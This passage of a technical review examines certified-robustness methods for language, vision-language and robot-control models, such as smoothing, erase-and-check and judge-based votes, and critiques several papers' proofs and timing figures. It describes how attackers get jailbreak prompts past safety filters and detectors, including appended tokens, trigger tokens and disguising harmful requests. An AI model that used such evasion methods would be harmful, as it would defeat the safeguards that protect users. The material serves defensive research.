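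Erasing also can't undo a substitution. If the attacker rewords the request, none of the shortened versions matches the original, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### Certificates for edited text

AdaptDel covers substitutions as well as insertions and deletions. Its smoothing only deletes words, which is enough because texts of different lengths can shrink to the same remnant. "Hand it slowly to her" and "hand it to her" can both become "hand her". Huang and colleagues let the deletion rate grow with the length of the text, according to

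rate = max(minimum rate, 1 − k/n),

where n is the number of words and k is roughly how many should survive in a long text. Earlier methods deleted the same share of every text, which removed more than necessary from short texts or less than possible from long ones.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa, an older and fairly small language model that they trained as a classifier. They used 4,000 samples per certificate and a 5% error level. One task was to predict the star rating of Yelp reviews, which average 134 words. A deletion rate of about 90% leaves about 13 words of an average review. The mean certified radius, with wrongly classified reviews counted as zero, was 0.99 words, compared with 0.75 for a fixed deletion rate. Accuracy was 57%, down from 69% without smoothing.

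The reported median number of texts covered by a certificate also grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That figure is correct, but it amounts to only four or five more edited words. Editing one word in a review already allows roughly ten million variants, and each further edit multiplies the count by a similar factor.

Replacing words with synonyms is meant to give the model more natural text. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) first uses a language model to reduce the input to its most important words. It then makes copies of the reduced input, masks random positions in each, fills the gaps with synonyms from a dictionary and similar sources, and discards copies whose meaning has drifted from the main group. ChatGPT-3.5 answers each remaining copy, and the majority answer becomes the output. With 1,000 copies per input, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for the sentiment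 of film reviews, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for school mathematics problems.

These radii depend on conditions that may not hold under attack. They count changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the original and may influence which words survive the shortening. The proof also assumes that a masked position is refilled in the same way whatever the original word was. Refilling with synonyms breaks this assumption, because "quickly" and "slowly" have different synonyms. The refilled word still carries information about the altered word, so masking the altered word no longer makes the two copies identical. Discarding copies before the count is also a problem, because the bound describes the full set of copies and the attacker's edit may change which ones are discarded.

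The mathematics result also shows that a word-level guarantee can cover changes that should alter the answer. Wang and colleagues are concerned with changes that preserve meaning, but the threat model in their theorem allows any replacement. A certified radius of one word therefore means that the answer stays the same even when "three apples" becomes "five apples", so a correct solver should fail to qualify for that certificate on most problems.

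Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report far larger radii. In their threat model, an attacker can change tokens in the user's part of the prompt but not in the fixed instructions around it. The certificate covers whether the model refuses or complies. In each copy of the prompt, they hide a random share of the user's tokens by blocking the model's attention to them, which preserves the positions of the others. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on prompts with missing tokens so that it would judge them better, and used 100,000 samples per certificate. With 70% of the tokens kept, they report a mean radius of 14.6 tokens in one experiment and a median of 8 in another.

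The proof in the same paper rules out these numbers. It gives the condition derived above, p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem and the algorithm use p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ, which is easier to satisfy. With 70% of the tokens kept, ρ = 0.3 for a single changed token. The proof's condition then requires a margin above 1.4, which is impossible because no margin can exceed 1, while the theorem's condition requires only a margin above 0.4.

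Cheng and colleagues' own example shows which version is right. In it, a model changes its answer whenever its input contains a certain trigger token. On the clean prompt the vote is unanimous, so the margin is 1 and the stated condition holds. Once the attacker inserts the trigger, 70% of the copies contain it and the vote flips, despite the certificate.

The condition in the proof means that a method of this kind must hide more than half of the tokens to certify anything. Even with only 10% kept, it can certify against at most six changed tokens, but the paper reports a median of 28. With 10% kept, the model scored 34.2% on a four-option exam in which guessing gives 25%. A developer could use the copies with hidden tokens only to decide whether to refuse, and answer from the full prompt, but the certificate would then cover only the refusal decision. The fine-tuning may still be useful,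 since every certificate based on hiding words depends on how well the model judges the remaining text.

### How far apart are tests and proofs?

Cheng and colleagues also tested their defence against a well-known automated attack, whose success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. This result doesn't depend on the faulty formula, but it is unclear how strongly it supports a claim of robustness, because defences that use randomness are hard to test.

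Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, ran a strengthened attack with full knowledge of the model and its defence on 50 AdvBench prompts. Four of the defences they tested were deterministic, including a filter for improbable text and a safety reminder added to the prompt. Across three open models, robustness was 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and deterministic defence, and 2% in the other. These defences had appeared stronger against attacks that did not take them into account, and they may still have practical value because real attackers usually know less about their target.

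The same attack failed on 62% to 88% of the prompts against three randomised defences. Chen and colleagues do not take this as evidence of robustness, arguing that the randomness makes successful attacks harder to find without removing them. The attacker could add 20 tokens, which is enough to disguise a harmful request from a safety detector as a request for a refusal. A low attack success rate against a defence that hides random tokens, such as Cheng and colleagues', is therefore weak evidence of robustness on its own.

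Chen and colleagues also computed lower bounds for these defences. They treat the worst case as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items under a weight constraint. Each item is a possible noisy copy, with one probability under the original prompt and another under the altered one. The original vote fixes the total probability, under the original prompt, of the copies labelled "harmful". The solver finds the set of copies that matches this total and has the smallest total probability under the altered prompt. If that smallest total stays above the detector's threshold, no alteration of the given size can get past the detector.

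When the noise consisted of random tokens from the whole vocabulary, a safety detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 token substitutions anywhere in the prompt. A Llama-3-8B detector reached 6.41 when the attacker could change tokens only in a reserved region at the end of the prompt. Unlike a synonym, a random token gives no information about the token it replaced, so this noise avoids the problem with CluCERT's proof.

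The proof covers about 6 tokens and the attack often fails with 20, so the true limit may lie anywhere between them. Erase-and-check has a theorem that holds against any attack in its threat model, whereas the defences that fell to 0% had none. Determinism itself is not why the filters and reminders failed, since erase-and-check is deterministic too.

### A verdict on a written reply

All of these methods need an output that can win a vote. A vote among written replies would rarely produce a majority, because two replies that differ by a comma count as different outputs, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ replies of 100 tokens.

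In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a second model to sort the replies into a few classes before the vote. They study vision-language models, which answer a text prompt about an image. An attacker can alter the image to make the model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. The prompt stays fixed, so ordinary Gaussian noise on the image is enough, and the standard smoothing formula applies to the two models together. They leave noise on the prompt's words for future work. The classes could also be robot commands from a fixed list or groups of replies with the same meaning, but their experiments certify only whether a reply is harmful.

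The second model can misjudge replies. If it is wrong with probability ε in either direction, and q is a lower bound on how often it returns the leading verdict, then the true share of such replies is at least

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

For q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, p is about 0.94. Mistakes in both directions shrink the measured majority, so the true majority is larger. Seferis and colleagues conclude that q is a safe lower bound on p, provided q exceeds one half and ε is below one half.

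That conclusion requires the judge's errors to be symmetric. Suppose that 70% of the replies are harmful, and the judge labels 40% of those harmless but never labels a harmless reply harmful. It then labels 58% of all replies harmless, so the system issues a valid certificate for the judge's verdict of "harmless", even though most of the model's replies are harmful.

Seferis and colleagues tested the vision-language model LLaVA 1.6, using the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the judge. They found that 100 samples give about half the certified radius that 10,000 samples give, which is about what the smoothing formula predicts for any model whose samples all agree. They report a saving of two to three orders of magnitude in samples with minimal loss. The saving is real, but halving the radius is a considerable loss. On four data-centre GPUs, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38.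 For one of the four harmful prompts shown individually in the paper, the model gave mostly harmful replies to the noisy images, so there was no safe majority to certify.

A smoothing certificate covers only the majority vote over noisy copies of the input. If the vote is 51% "harmless", a reply to one randomly chosen copy can still be harmful almost half the time, so a system has to act on the vote, for example by refusing whenever the majority verdict is "harmful".

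### How likely is a harmful reply?

Language models usually pick each token at random according to computed probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful reply on another. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. This method too relies on a judge, which may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a person.

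Sampling gives an upper bound on the probability that a reply is harmful. If none of n replies is harmful, that probability is at most 1 − 0.005^(1/n) at the 99% confidence level that Nazeri and colleagues use. The bound is about 0.5% after 1,000 replies and 0.05% after 10,000. When harm is rare, sampling gives only zero as a lower bound, so Nazeri and colleagues set out to find a lower bound above zero.

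The method treats all possible replies as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a partial reply is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. Once the judge marks a partial reply as harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so the method adds the partial reply's whole probability to a running total. This total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful reply. The search uses the model's internal activations to steer towards harmful branches. With poor guidance it would find fewer of them, but the total would still be a valid lower bound.

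This new bound is a lower bound on how unsafe a model is, so it cannot show that the model is safe. A safety case would need the upper bound, which still relies on sampling and holds only with the stated confidence. Both bounds also depend on settings such as "temperature", which controls how random the model's choices are. In the paper's example, a model gave no harmful replies in the sample at a lower temperature and four at a higher one, with the same prompt.

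These bounds hold for a fixed input and cover only the model's random choices, whereas a robustness certificate covers changes to the input. Adding one comma makes a new prompt to which neither bound applies. A robust refusal vote also doesn't measure how often a single call to the model goes wrong.

Ideally, a certificate would guarantee a small probability of harm for every altered prompt in the set. The word-subset argument gives such a bound for a model that answers from one randomly thinned copy of the prompt, but the bound is weak. With five of 20 words kept and one word changed, the probability of harm can rise by up to 1 − ρ, or 25 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would mean keeping only one word in a hundred, so hiding words can't certify that a rare event stays rare, although it can protect a majority answer.

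### What each method certifies

Almost every result in the table concerns a label or a refusal. CluCERT comes closest to certifying content, but its certificate for mathematics problems covers only the final number, not the reasoning that leads to it. The replies "use the left tray" and "use the right tray" are both harmless, so a certified verdict of "harmless" allows either.

| Method | Altered inputs covered | Certified property | Model | Reported result |
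|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, Kumar and colleagues | Up to 20 tokens added at the end of a harmful prompt | A filter still flags the prompt | Llama 2 as the filter | 92% of harmful prompts |
| AdaptDel, Huang and colleagues | Inserted, deleted or substituted words | Class label | RoBERTa | Mean radius 0.99 words on Yelp reviews |
| Knapsack bounds, Chen and colleagues | Substituted tokens | A detector still flags the prompt | GPT-4o; Llama-3-8B | Mean radius 2.02 tokens anywhere; 6.41 in a reserved region at the end |
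| CluCERT, Wang and colleagues | Substituted words in a shortened input | Class label or final number | ChatGPT-3.5 | Mean radius 1.16 to 3.51 words, under an assumption that synonyms break |
| Smoothing with hidden tokens, Cheng and colleagues | Changed tokens in the user's part of the prompt | Refusal or compliance | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Median 8 and mean 14.6 tokens with 70% kept; zero by the paper's own proof |
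| Smoothing with a judge, Seferis and colleagues | Small changes to the image, with the text fixed | Majority verdict, harmful or harmless | LLaVA 1.6 with Gemma 2 as the judge | 100 samples give about half the radius of 10,000 |
| Probability bounds, Nazeri and colleagues | None; one fixed prompt | Range for the probability of a harmful reply | Generative language models | Exact lower bound; upper bound with stated confidence |

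## Why does a certificate about text or images say little about a machine's action?

A robustness certificate covers only how the model maps a set of inputs to an output. Suppose someone tells the robot arm at the bench, "Pick up the small red screwdriver from the left tray and slowly hand it to the person at the bench." Whether anyone gets hurt also depends on which inputs arrive and where the person's hand is when the screwdriver reaches it.

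### One word or fourteen

Text certificates usually count changed words. Changing "left" to "right" in an instruction changes only one word, so a certificate for one changed word would guarantee that a robot arm still goes to the left tray when someone asks for the right one. A model that follows both instructions correctly therefore can't have a certified radius of one word around either instruction. More generally, a correct model's certified radius is always smaller than the distance to the nearest input that calls for a different action. Better certification methods can't raise this limit, because a certificate that covered that input would prove that the model gets one of the two inputs wrong.

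Rewording causes the opposite problem. "Your colleague at the bench needs the little red screwdriver in the left-hand tray, so pass it over gently" asks for the same motion as the original, but deletes or replaces at least 14 of the original's 20 words. Methods that hide words could certify at most nine changed words, even if each copy kept only one of the 20.

An instruction that should change the action is one edit away, while one that should leave it unchanged is at least 14 edits away, so any radius that includes the second also includes the first. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of defences for prompts, makes the general point that a guarantee does not apply when an attack breaks its assumptions.

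A developer can avoid word counts by listing the allowed instructions. If the robot accepts only 200 fixed sentences, engineers can test the model on every one of them with a given image. If the model is deterministic, these tests prove exactly how it responds to each sentence with that image. The proof does not cover other sentences, so the robot has to reject them, and the user loses the free-form language that was a reason for using a language model.

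### A hand, a shadow and a sign

Distances between images are just as poor a guide to meaning. Suppose a hand enters the corner of a camera image of 448 by 448 pixels. It covers a patch of 40 by 40 pixels and changes each of the patch's 4,800 numbers by 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The Euclidean distance between the new image and the original is about 21. If the lights dim instead and every number in the image falls by 0.05, the distance is about 39. The robot should react to the hand and ignore the dimming, but any Euclidean ball around the original image that includes the dimmed image also includes the image with the hand.

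Both changes lie far outside the radius of about 0.95 worked out earlier for smoothing with noise of 0.25, but some important changes lie inside it. In poor light, a hand in a grey glove above a grey bench might change the same 4,800 numbers by only 3 steps out of 255, a distance of about 0.82. If the arm's motion is certified not to change within a radius of 0.95 around the image without the hand, the certificate proves that the arm will make the same motion when the hand is there.

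A set of images also can't specify when a robot should obey a printed sign. Suppose a notice on the left tray reads "Do not hand over these tools". The robot should obey it if a supervisor put it there for this job, but should perhaps ignore it if it's left over from yesterday. The pixels are the same in both cases. The right action depends on who has authority over the robot, which the camera doesn't record.

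Cullen and colleagues observe that a certified radius of 2 means little on its own, because every other clean example in a dataset might lie within that distance, or none might. A slight knock to a camera rotates or shifts its images, and they note that the usual distance-based threat models are unlikely to cover such changes.

### Does a certificate make the system secure?

These gaps are part of a broader argument in Cullen and colleagues' position paper that certified robustness does not yet imply security. In a typical experiment, researchers compute a certificate for a clean test image whose correct label they know. From the radius, they know how far an attacker would have to move that image to cause an error. A deployed model, however, may receive an image that an attacker has already altered. The altered image can have a certificate of its own, and the nearest input with a different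 label may then be the clean original.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether an input has been attacked, and that the only reliable and actionable signal is a missing certificate.

The conclusion about detection follows, but a defender may not need to detect the attack. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.9. The clean original is within 0.5 of the received image, so it lies inside the certified ball and gets the same label. Any attack therefore left the output unchanged. Cullen and colleagues concede that predictions stay constant when the attacker keeps within the certified bound, and this holds whether the bound is computed for the clean image or the altered one. An attack that succeeds and leaves an image with a certified radius of 0.9 must have moved that image by at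 least 0.9.

The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can justify the bound on the attacker. An engineer can measure how much image compression or sensor noise changes a picture. Nobody can set a comparable limit on what people may put on a workbench, so the position paper's warning applies more strongly to robots than to many other systems. Even with a justified bound, the certificate shows only that the model would have given the same answer to the clean image, and that answer may be wrong.

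A missing certificate is also harder to interpret than the paper suggests. A harmless frame may lack one because it is blurred or because the system took too few samples. A missing certificate is therefore a reason for caution, but weak evidence of an attack.

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but argue that the word "guarantee" can lead developers to neglect other protections. They support this claim about developers' behavior with a comparison to differential privacy, a mathematical approach to protecting personal data whose guarantees, they argue, can turn into advertising. They don't present data on developers who relied too heavily on robustness certificates. The mathematical part of their argument doesn't depend on the claim about behavior.

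### Words and pixels together

The position paper calls for, among other things, certificates that cover more than one kind of change. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) partly meets this request with a method that certifies a model against an attacker who changes both the text and the image.

Separate certificates for text and images don't amount to a joint certificate, because each holds only if the other input stays fixed. Suppose a smoothed safety classifier makes many copies of a request, hides a particular word in 70% of them, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image. It labels the request "unsafe" if more than half of the copies are classified that way, and on the clean input 90% are. If an attacker changes the word, the share can fall to 60%. If the attacker instead moves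 the image by a distance of σ, the share can fall to 61%, so the verdict survives either change alone.

Now let the attacker do both. In the 30% of copies that show the word, every verdict may flip. Among the other 70%, as few as 86% may have been "unsafe" to begin with, and moving the image can reduce that to 53%. The total is 0.7 × 0.53, or about 37%, so the verdict may change. In symbols, the worst-case share is

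β · Φ(Φ⁻¹((p_A − (1 − β)) / β) − r/σ),

where β is the probability that a copy hides the changed word, p_A the share on the clean input, r the distance the image moves, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution used earlier for ordinary smoothing. For d changed words, β^d takes the place of β.

Delattre and colleagues' theorem also covers other text noise, such as random token replacement. It uses the ratio of each possible noisy copy's probability after the attack to its probability before. The text and image noise are independent, so this ratio is the text ratio multiplied by the image ratio. The worst possible classifier labels the copies with the lowest ratios "unsafe", which minimizes the share of "unsafe" verdicts after the attack. Because the image noise is Gaussian, a single cut-off on the ratio matches the clean share exactly, and a simple numerical search finds it. The calculation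 takes less than a second once the model has judged the copies.

The method was tested on LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies pairs of text and image as safe or unsafe. The main test used 400 internet memes in which the text and the picture are each safe alone but unsafe together. The reported average radii cover 100 of these pairs, on which at least one of the compared methods certified something. When the attacker could only add tokens at the end, the average image radius with one added token was 3.76, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that assumed fixed text. The average number of added tokens covered was 3.07, compared with 3.26 with a fixed image. Protecting both inputs together therefore reduced the averages only slightly in this setting. However, the averages overstate the method's performance because they leave out pairs that no method could certify. At three added tokens and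 an image radius of 0.5, 36% to 38% of pairs could be certified, and with five or more added tokens, almost none could.

A very low decision threshold also enlarges the certified radius. The system answers "unsafe" if more than 0.0046% of noisy copies get that verdict, so one flagged copy in 10,000 is enough. If all 10,000 samples agree, the image radius can be as large as 7.2σ with this threshold, but only 3.3σ with a majority vote. A low threshold makes sense for a safety filter, where a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. It would also make a robot refuse harmless requests more often, and the certificates for unsafe pairs don't measure how often.

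Results were much weaker when the attacker could change any token. The joint method certified only 0.33 tokens on average, compared with 1.02 for the text-only method. Delattre and colleagues give the example of a meme with the caption "Look how many people love you", where replacing "love" with "hate" can flip the verdict, as in the tray problem. At the rate used in the main experiments, noise that could fall anywhere in the text also cut accuracy to about a third, while noise confined to the end left accuracy above 90%.

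Delattre and colleagues also compare their method with MMCert, which hides random parts of both inputs. When MMCert kept half of each input, the average share of "unsafe" verdicts fell from 100% to 12%, and they count none of the 100 pairs as above the threshold. But 12% is far more than 0.0046%, so this comparison must have used a higher threshold than the main experiment. The fall is still informative, because when the meaning depends on how a few words relate to one part of a picture, hiding either usually destroys it.

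The meaning of a robot instruction nearly always depends on text and image together. For example, "the left tray" has no physical meaning without an image of the bench. In MM-SafetyBench, a general collection of 1,680 text-image pairs, only 7.5% were unsafe purely because of the combination. A joint certificate for text and images is therefore more relevant to a robot than to a typical chatbot.

The theorem could in principle cover joint readings, since it applies to any mix of discrete and continuous inputs. Delattre and colleagues also applied it to census records that combine numbers with categories. An engineer would have to scale the inputs carefully, because noise of 0.25 may be tolerable in pixel values but amounts to 14 degrees in a joint angle measured in radians. The default procedure also takes about 500 seconds per input on a data-centre GPU, and it certifies a yes-or-no verdict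 rather than the motion a policy has to produce.

### From a stable output to a safe motion

Voting among motions has the same problem as voting among written replies. OpenVLA divides each of its seven action dimensions into 256 steps, which allows about 7 × 10¹⁶ actions. Copies of the same image could therefore all produce acceptable motions without any one action winning a majority.

The smoothing formula also works for the average of any quantity with a fixed range, so a robot could get a certificate for a continuous action by averaging its proposed positions instead. Suppose the model chooses how far left or right the hand passes, from 10 centimetres left to 10 centimetres right, and its average choice over noisy copies of the image is in the middle. With noise of 0.25, changing the image by a distance of 0.1 can shift that average by at most 3.1 centimetres.

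The certificate can also guarantee a collision. Suppose a mug eight centimetres wide stands in the middle and the model can produce two good paths, one on each side. If the path goes left for half of the copies and right for the other half, the average path runs into the mug. Shifting that path by 3.1 centimetres isn't enough to clear the mug, so the arm hits it for every image the certificate covers. Li and colleagues point out that decoders that refine random noise into an action represent several valid motions more faithfully than a model that predicts one vector. Averaging the decoders' outputs removes that advantage.

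It is better to certify a property that all good motions share, such as "the path stays clear of the mug", so that paths to the left and to the right count as the same answer. If 100,000 noisy copies of the image all yield clear paths, then even after the image changes by a distance of σ, the path from a single noisy copy is clear with probability at least 99.7%, at the confidence level used earlier. But another component has to check whether a path is clear, and it needs the mug's position to do so. If it relies on the same camera image as the policy, an object missing from the image can be missing from both calculations.

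Even a well-chosen property may no longer hold by the time the arm moves. Suppose a certificate correctly shows that every altered version of a frame gives the same slow, clear path to the handover point. After the camera takes the frame, the person reaches across the bench at one metre a second, so the hand has moved 28 centimetres by the time the last action in the chunk begins. The hand is now in the certified path, and the arm follows that path and strikes it with the screwdriver.

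A changed output can also be harmless. Suppose glare on the bench makes the arm pass the mug on the left instead of the right, but the tool still arrives slowly at the correct place. No certificate can guarantee an unchanged path here, even though nothing has gone wrong. The same is true if the glare makes the arm pause for a second. Erase-and-check gained much of its strength by guarding against only one kind of error, and a robot certificate could likewise rule out unsafe movement while allowing unnecessary stops. That works only where stopping is safe, which it may not be if the arm is holding a heavy part above someone's hand.

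Stability does have a use when something else establishes a margin of safety. Suppose the arm's path on the clean image would keep the tool a distance m from where the hand was when the camera took the picture. If a certificate limits the change in the path to b, and the hand moves at most v metres a second for t seconds, contact is impossible as long as

m > b + v·t.

With b at 3.1 centimetres and v·t at 28, the margin has to exceed 31 centimetres. The certificate accounts for only a tenth of that. The rest depends on how fast the person moves and how old the image is. The calculation also assumes that a sensor located the hand correctly and that the motors follow the path accurately.

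Li and colleagues note that a content filter can't correct a physical action after the fact. An operator can withhold a chatbot's harmful reply before anyone reads it, but once a machine has hit someone, a better output afterward doesn't undo the injury.

### Is there a mathematical limit?

Even if researchers could define the right inputs and outputs, robustness might conflict with doing the task well. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, claims to prove such a limit for VLA models. The proof uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. Entropy, H, is the total uncertainty in a quantity. The inequality is

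I(A*; A) + I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ) ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃).

A* is the expert's action, A is the model's action on the clean input X, and Ã is its action on the altered input X̃. The alteration is δ. The first term on the left is Tai's measure of capability, which is how much the model's action reveals about the expert's. The other two terms measure robustness, which is how much the clean and altered actions reveal about each other, minus how much the clean action reveals about the attack.

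The result assumes a finite set of actions, or continuous actions rounded to a fixed precision. It also assumes that the distribution of tasks is fixed and that the altered action depends on the clean situation only through the altered input. It excludes attacks on the training data, hidden triggers and changes in the kind of situation the robot meets. The model's action can't contain more information about the expert's action than the entropy of the expert's action, so capability is at most H(A*). Processing data can't create information, so the model's clean and altered actions can't share more information than the clean and altered inputs do, and robustness is at most I(X; X̃). Adding these two limits gives the inequality.

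That last step doesn't create a trade-off. If two quantities each have their own upper limit, their sum is limited too, but raising one needn't lower the other. Tai's paper gives an example in which a policy reaches both maxima at once, under noise that doesn't depend on the input. There might still be a trade-off for attacks tailored to each input, but this inequality doesn't establish one. The limit also depends partly on the model, because the theorem lets the attacker tailor δ to the policy, which can change I(X; X̃).

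The inequality hardly constrains current systems. Tai measured OpenVLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. With pixel changes of up to 4 steps out of 255, capability and robustness together came to about 8 nats, while the estimated limit was almost 5,000. A tighter version, based on the image features that OpenVLA uses, gave limits of 86 to 142 nats for changes of up to 8 steps, and capability used 5% to 9% of that. Both estimates treat the attack as Gaussian noise. A calculated change can preserve more information than that, so the true limits may be even looser. Tai also reports no violations in 308 test settings, which mainly checks the estimates and the code, because a proved inequality can't be violated.

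The robustness measure can also rise while the model succeeds less often. On one group of LIBERO tasks, Tai increased the allowed pixel change from 2 to 4, 8 and 16 steps. OpenVLA succeeded in five, four, two and none of six runs, while measured robustness rose slightly, from 1.26 to 1.46 nats. Six runs per setting give only rough success rates, but the two measures clearly moved in opposite directions. Mutual information measures how well one action predicts another, even if the second action is wrong. If an attack made the arm go left every time it should go right, and right every time it should go left, the clean and altered actions would predict each other perfectly.

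According to Tai's summary of earlier work, fine-tuning a VLA model on attacked inputs typically restores 10% to 50% of the lost robustness but lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 5% to 15%. These figures reflect today's training methods, and a better method might reduce the loss of accuracy.

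## Can a certificate be computed within the time a control loop allows?

The processor of the arm at the bench is free for only 100 milliseconds between policy calls, which is enough time for one more call. Certificates for large models usually take dozens to thousands of calls, so whether one can be computed in time depends largely on how fast each call is.

### How long one call takes

Recent papers report call times for different set-ups. Wen and colleagues combined measured processor times for the VLA model π0.5 with assumed network delays. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) used one desktop computer to time OpenVLA and a model that steers a robotic endoscope. *IMLE-VLA* (2026) describes a decoder that produces actions in a single step instead of refining them repeatedly. *vla.cpp* (2026) tested a small model, SmolVLA, on four computing backends.

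Two other papers report timings for language models that write text. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) uses Llama 3 to advise a driver. In *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025), a language model writes task specifications in formal logic and revises them until a checker finds that they comply with given safety rules.

| Model | Hardware | Time per call | Source |
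|---|---|---|---|
| IMLE-VLA | Data-centre GPU | 18 ms | *IMLE-VLA* |
| π0.5 | Desktop GPU over Wi-Fi | 38 ms | Wen and colleagues |
| EndoVLA-OOV | Desktop GPU | 70 ms | *EndoVLA-OOV* |
| π0.5 | Computer on board the robot | 73 ms | Wen and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | Desktop GPU | 191 ms | *EndoVLA-OOV* |
| π0.5 | Data-centre GPU over a slow connection | 218 ms | Wen and colleagues |
| SmolVLA | Four backends | 111 to 3,653 ms | *vla.cpp* |
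| Llama 3 with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters | Workstation | 186, 250 and 613 ms (longest of 300 runs) | *Agentic Driving Coach* |
| Language model writing specifications | Workstation GPU | 792 ms per attempt, including the check | *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* |

π0.5 takes nearly six times as long in its slowest set-up as in its fastest. In simulation, Wen and colleagues had it place a bowl on a plate that moved at 0.075 metres a second. With the best way of executing chunks for each set-up, it succeeded 95.0% of the time at 38 milliseconds and 41.5% at 218. Published speeds for a single model also disagree. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) lists about 160 milliseconds for OpenVLA, compared with 191 in the table and the 321 that Black and colleagues cite for a tuned version.

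Some headline figures can make a system seem faster than it would be in a control loop. The paper on specifications reports 1.16 seconds per finished specification, after an average of 4.3 attempts, but that figure comes from processing 20 requests together. At the single-request speed, 4.3 attempts take about 3.4 seconds. Nearly all of that is the language model's writing time, since the formal check takes only 32 milliseconds per attempt. EndoVLA-OOV can in theory produce 285 actions a second because it predicts 20 per call, but it processes only 14 new images a second.

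### What action chunks hide

The simplest way to execute chunks is to alternate between moving and waiting. In the SmolVLA tests, a robot arm executed 25 actions at 20 a second and then stood still until the next chunk arrived. The average rate is then

S / (L + S·Δt),

where S is the number of actions executed, L the round-trip time and Δt the interval between actions. The measured rate was 17.7 actions a second with the fastest backend and 5.0 with the slowest.

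A robot can avoid the pause by starting the next model call while it is still moving. *CT-VAM* (2026) reports that this hid all of a model's computing time on a desktop GPU, so the robot kept its full 20 actions a second. The method works only while actions from the previous call remain. In Wen and colleagues' tests, π0.5 predicted ten actions of 50 milliseconds each and normally executed five before switching to the next set, so the other five could cover a delay of up to 250 milliseconds.

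Removing the pause doesn't make the image any newer. If a robot executes H actions from each chunk and a call takes as long as L actions, the average age of the image behind an action is

(H − 1)/2 + L

action intervals, whether the robot pauses or not. For the arm at the bench, H is 10, L is 5 and each interval is 20 milliseconds, so the average is 190 milliseconds. Wen and colleagues' results fit this picture. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, overlapping raised π0.5's success at dropping a package into a moving basket from 48.5% to 81.5%, because that task needs steady motion more than precision. On tasks that need precise placement or grasping, overlapping did not reliably make up for the delay.

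More frequent queries give the robot newer images. With a call time of 50 milliseconds and a plate speed of 0.125 metres a second, querying after every action instead of every fifth raised success at placing the bowl from 51.5% to 70.0%. The free 100 milliseconds in the arm's control period could therefore be used for more queries instead of a certificate. Starting a new call as soon as the last one finished would reduce the average age of the arm's images from 190 to 140 milliseconds, but computing a certificate on the same processor would prevent that gain.

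Two-speed designs put a simple, fast controller beneath the model. *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with an arm, controlled by a VLA model. The arm receives ten actions as one two-second trajectory. The walking base accepts only immediate commands, so a separate program sends them 50 times a second. Between the model's answers, this program holds the body's tilt and sets the walking speed to zero, so the base stands still if an answer is late. That is a sensible default on level ground, but the program has no information about the scene and can't check whether standing still is safe.

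### The cost of a certificate at the bench

At 100 milliseconds per call, a smoothing certificate with 100,000 samples takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. The table gives figures for smaller sample counts at the same error level as before (0.001), assuming that every sample agrees and that the processor does nothing else.

| Samples | Time | Policy queries due in that time | Certified radius |
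|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 5 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 50 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 500 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 5,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 50,000 | 3.8σ |

Ten is the minimum, because fewer unanimous samples can't establish a majority at this error level.

Batching, or processing many samples at once, saves a good deal of time. Seferis and colleagues found that certification took about 1.6 seconds for any number of samples up to roughly 50, and longer beyond that. If the arm's processor could likewise handle 50 images in the time of one, a certificate would just fit into the free 100 milliseconds. Its radius would be about 1.1σ, or 0.28 when the noise level σ is 0.25. Spread evenly over a 448-by-448-pixel image, that radius allows each color value to change by less than a tenth of a brightness step.

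Even this is optimistic, because Seferis and colleagues used four data-centre GPUs and a model that wrote replies one token at a time, which usually leaves a GPU with spare capacity. A VLA model spends more of its time processing the image, so extra images are likely to slow it sooner. Seferis and colleagues also note that the saving may disappear on a server that already combines requests from many users.

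Using a faster model doesn't solve the timing problem either. At IMLE-VLA's speed, 11 calls fit into a 200-millisecond period. One call has to produce the action, so ten are left for the certificate, which is the bare minimum. According to *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), call time grows roughly in proportion to model size. If that also held for much smaller models, running 100 samples in the time of one call would require a model a hundredth of the size, and the certificate would cover only that smaller model. For π0, a hundredth is about 30 million parameters, close to the 35 million of RT-1, a 2022 Google robot model that Li and colleagues describe.

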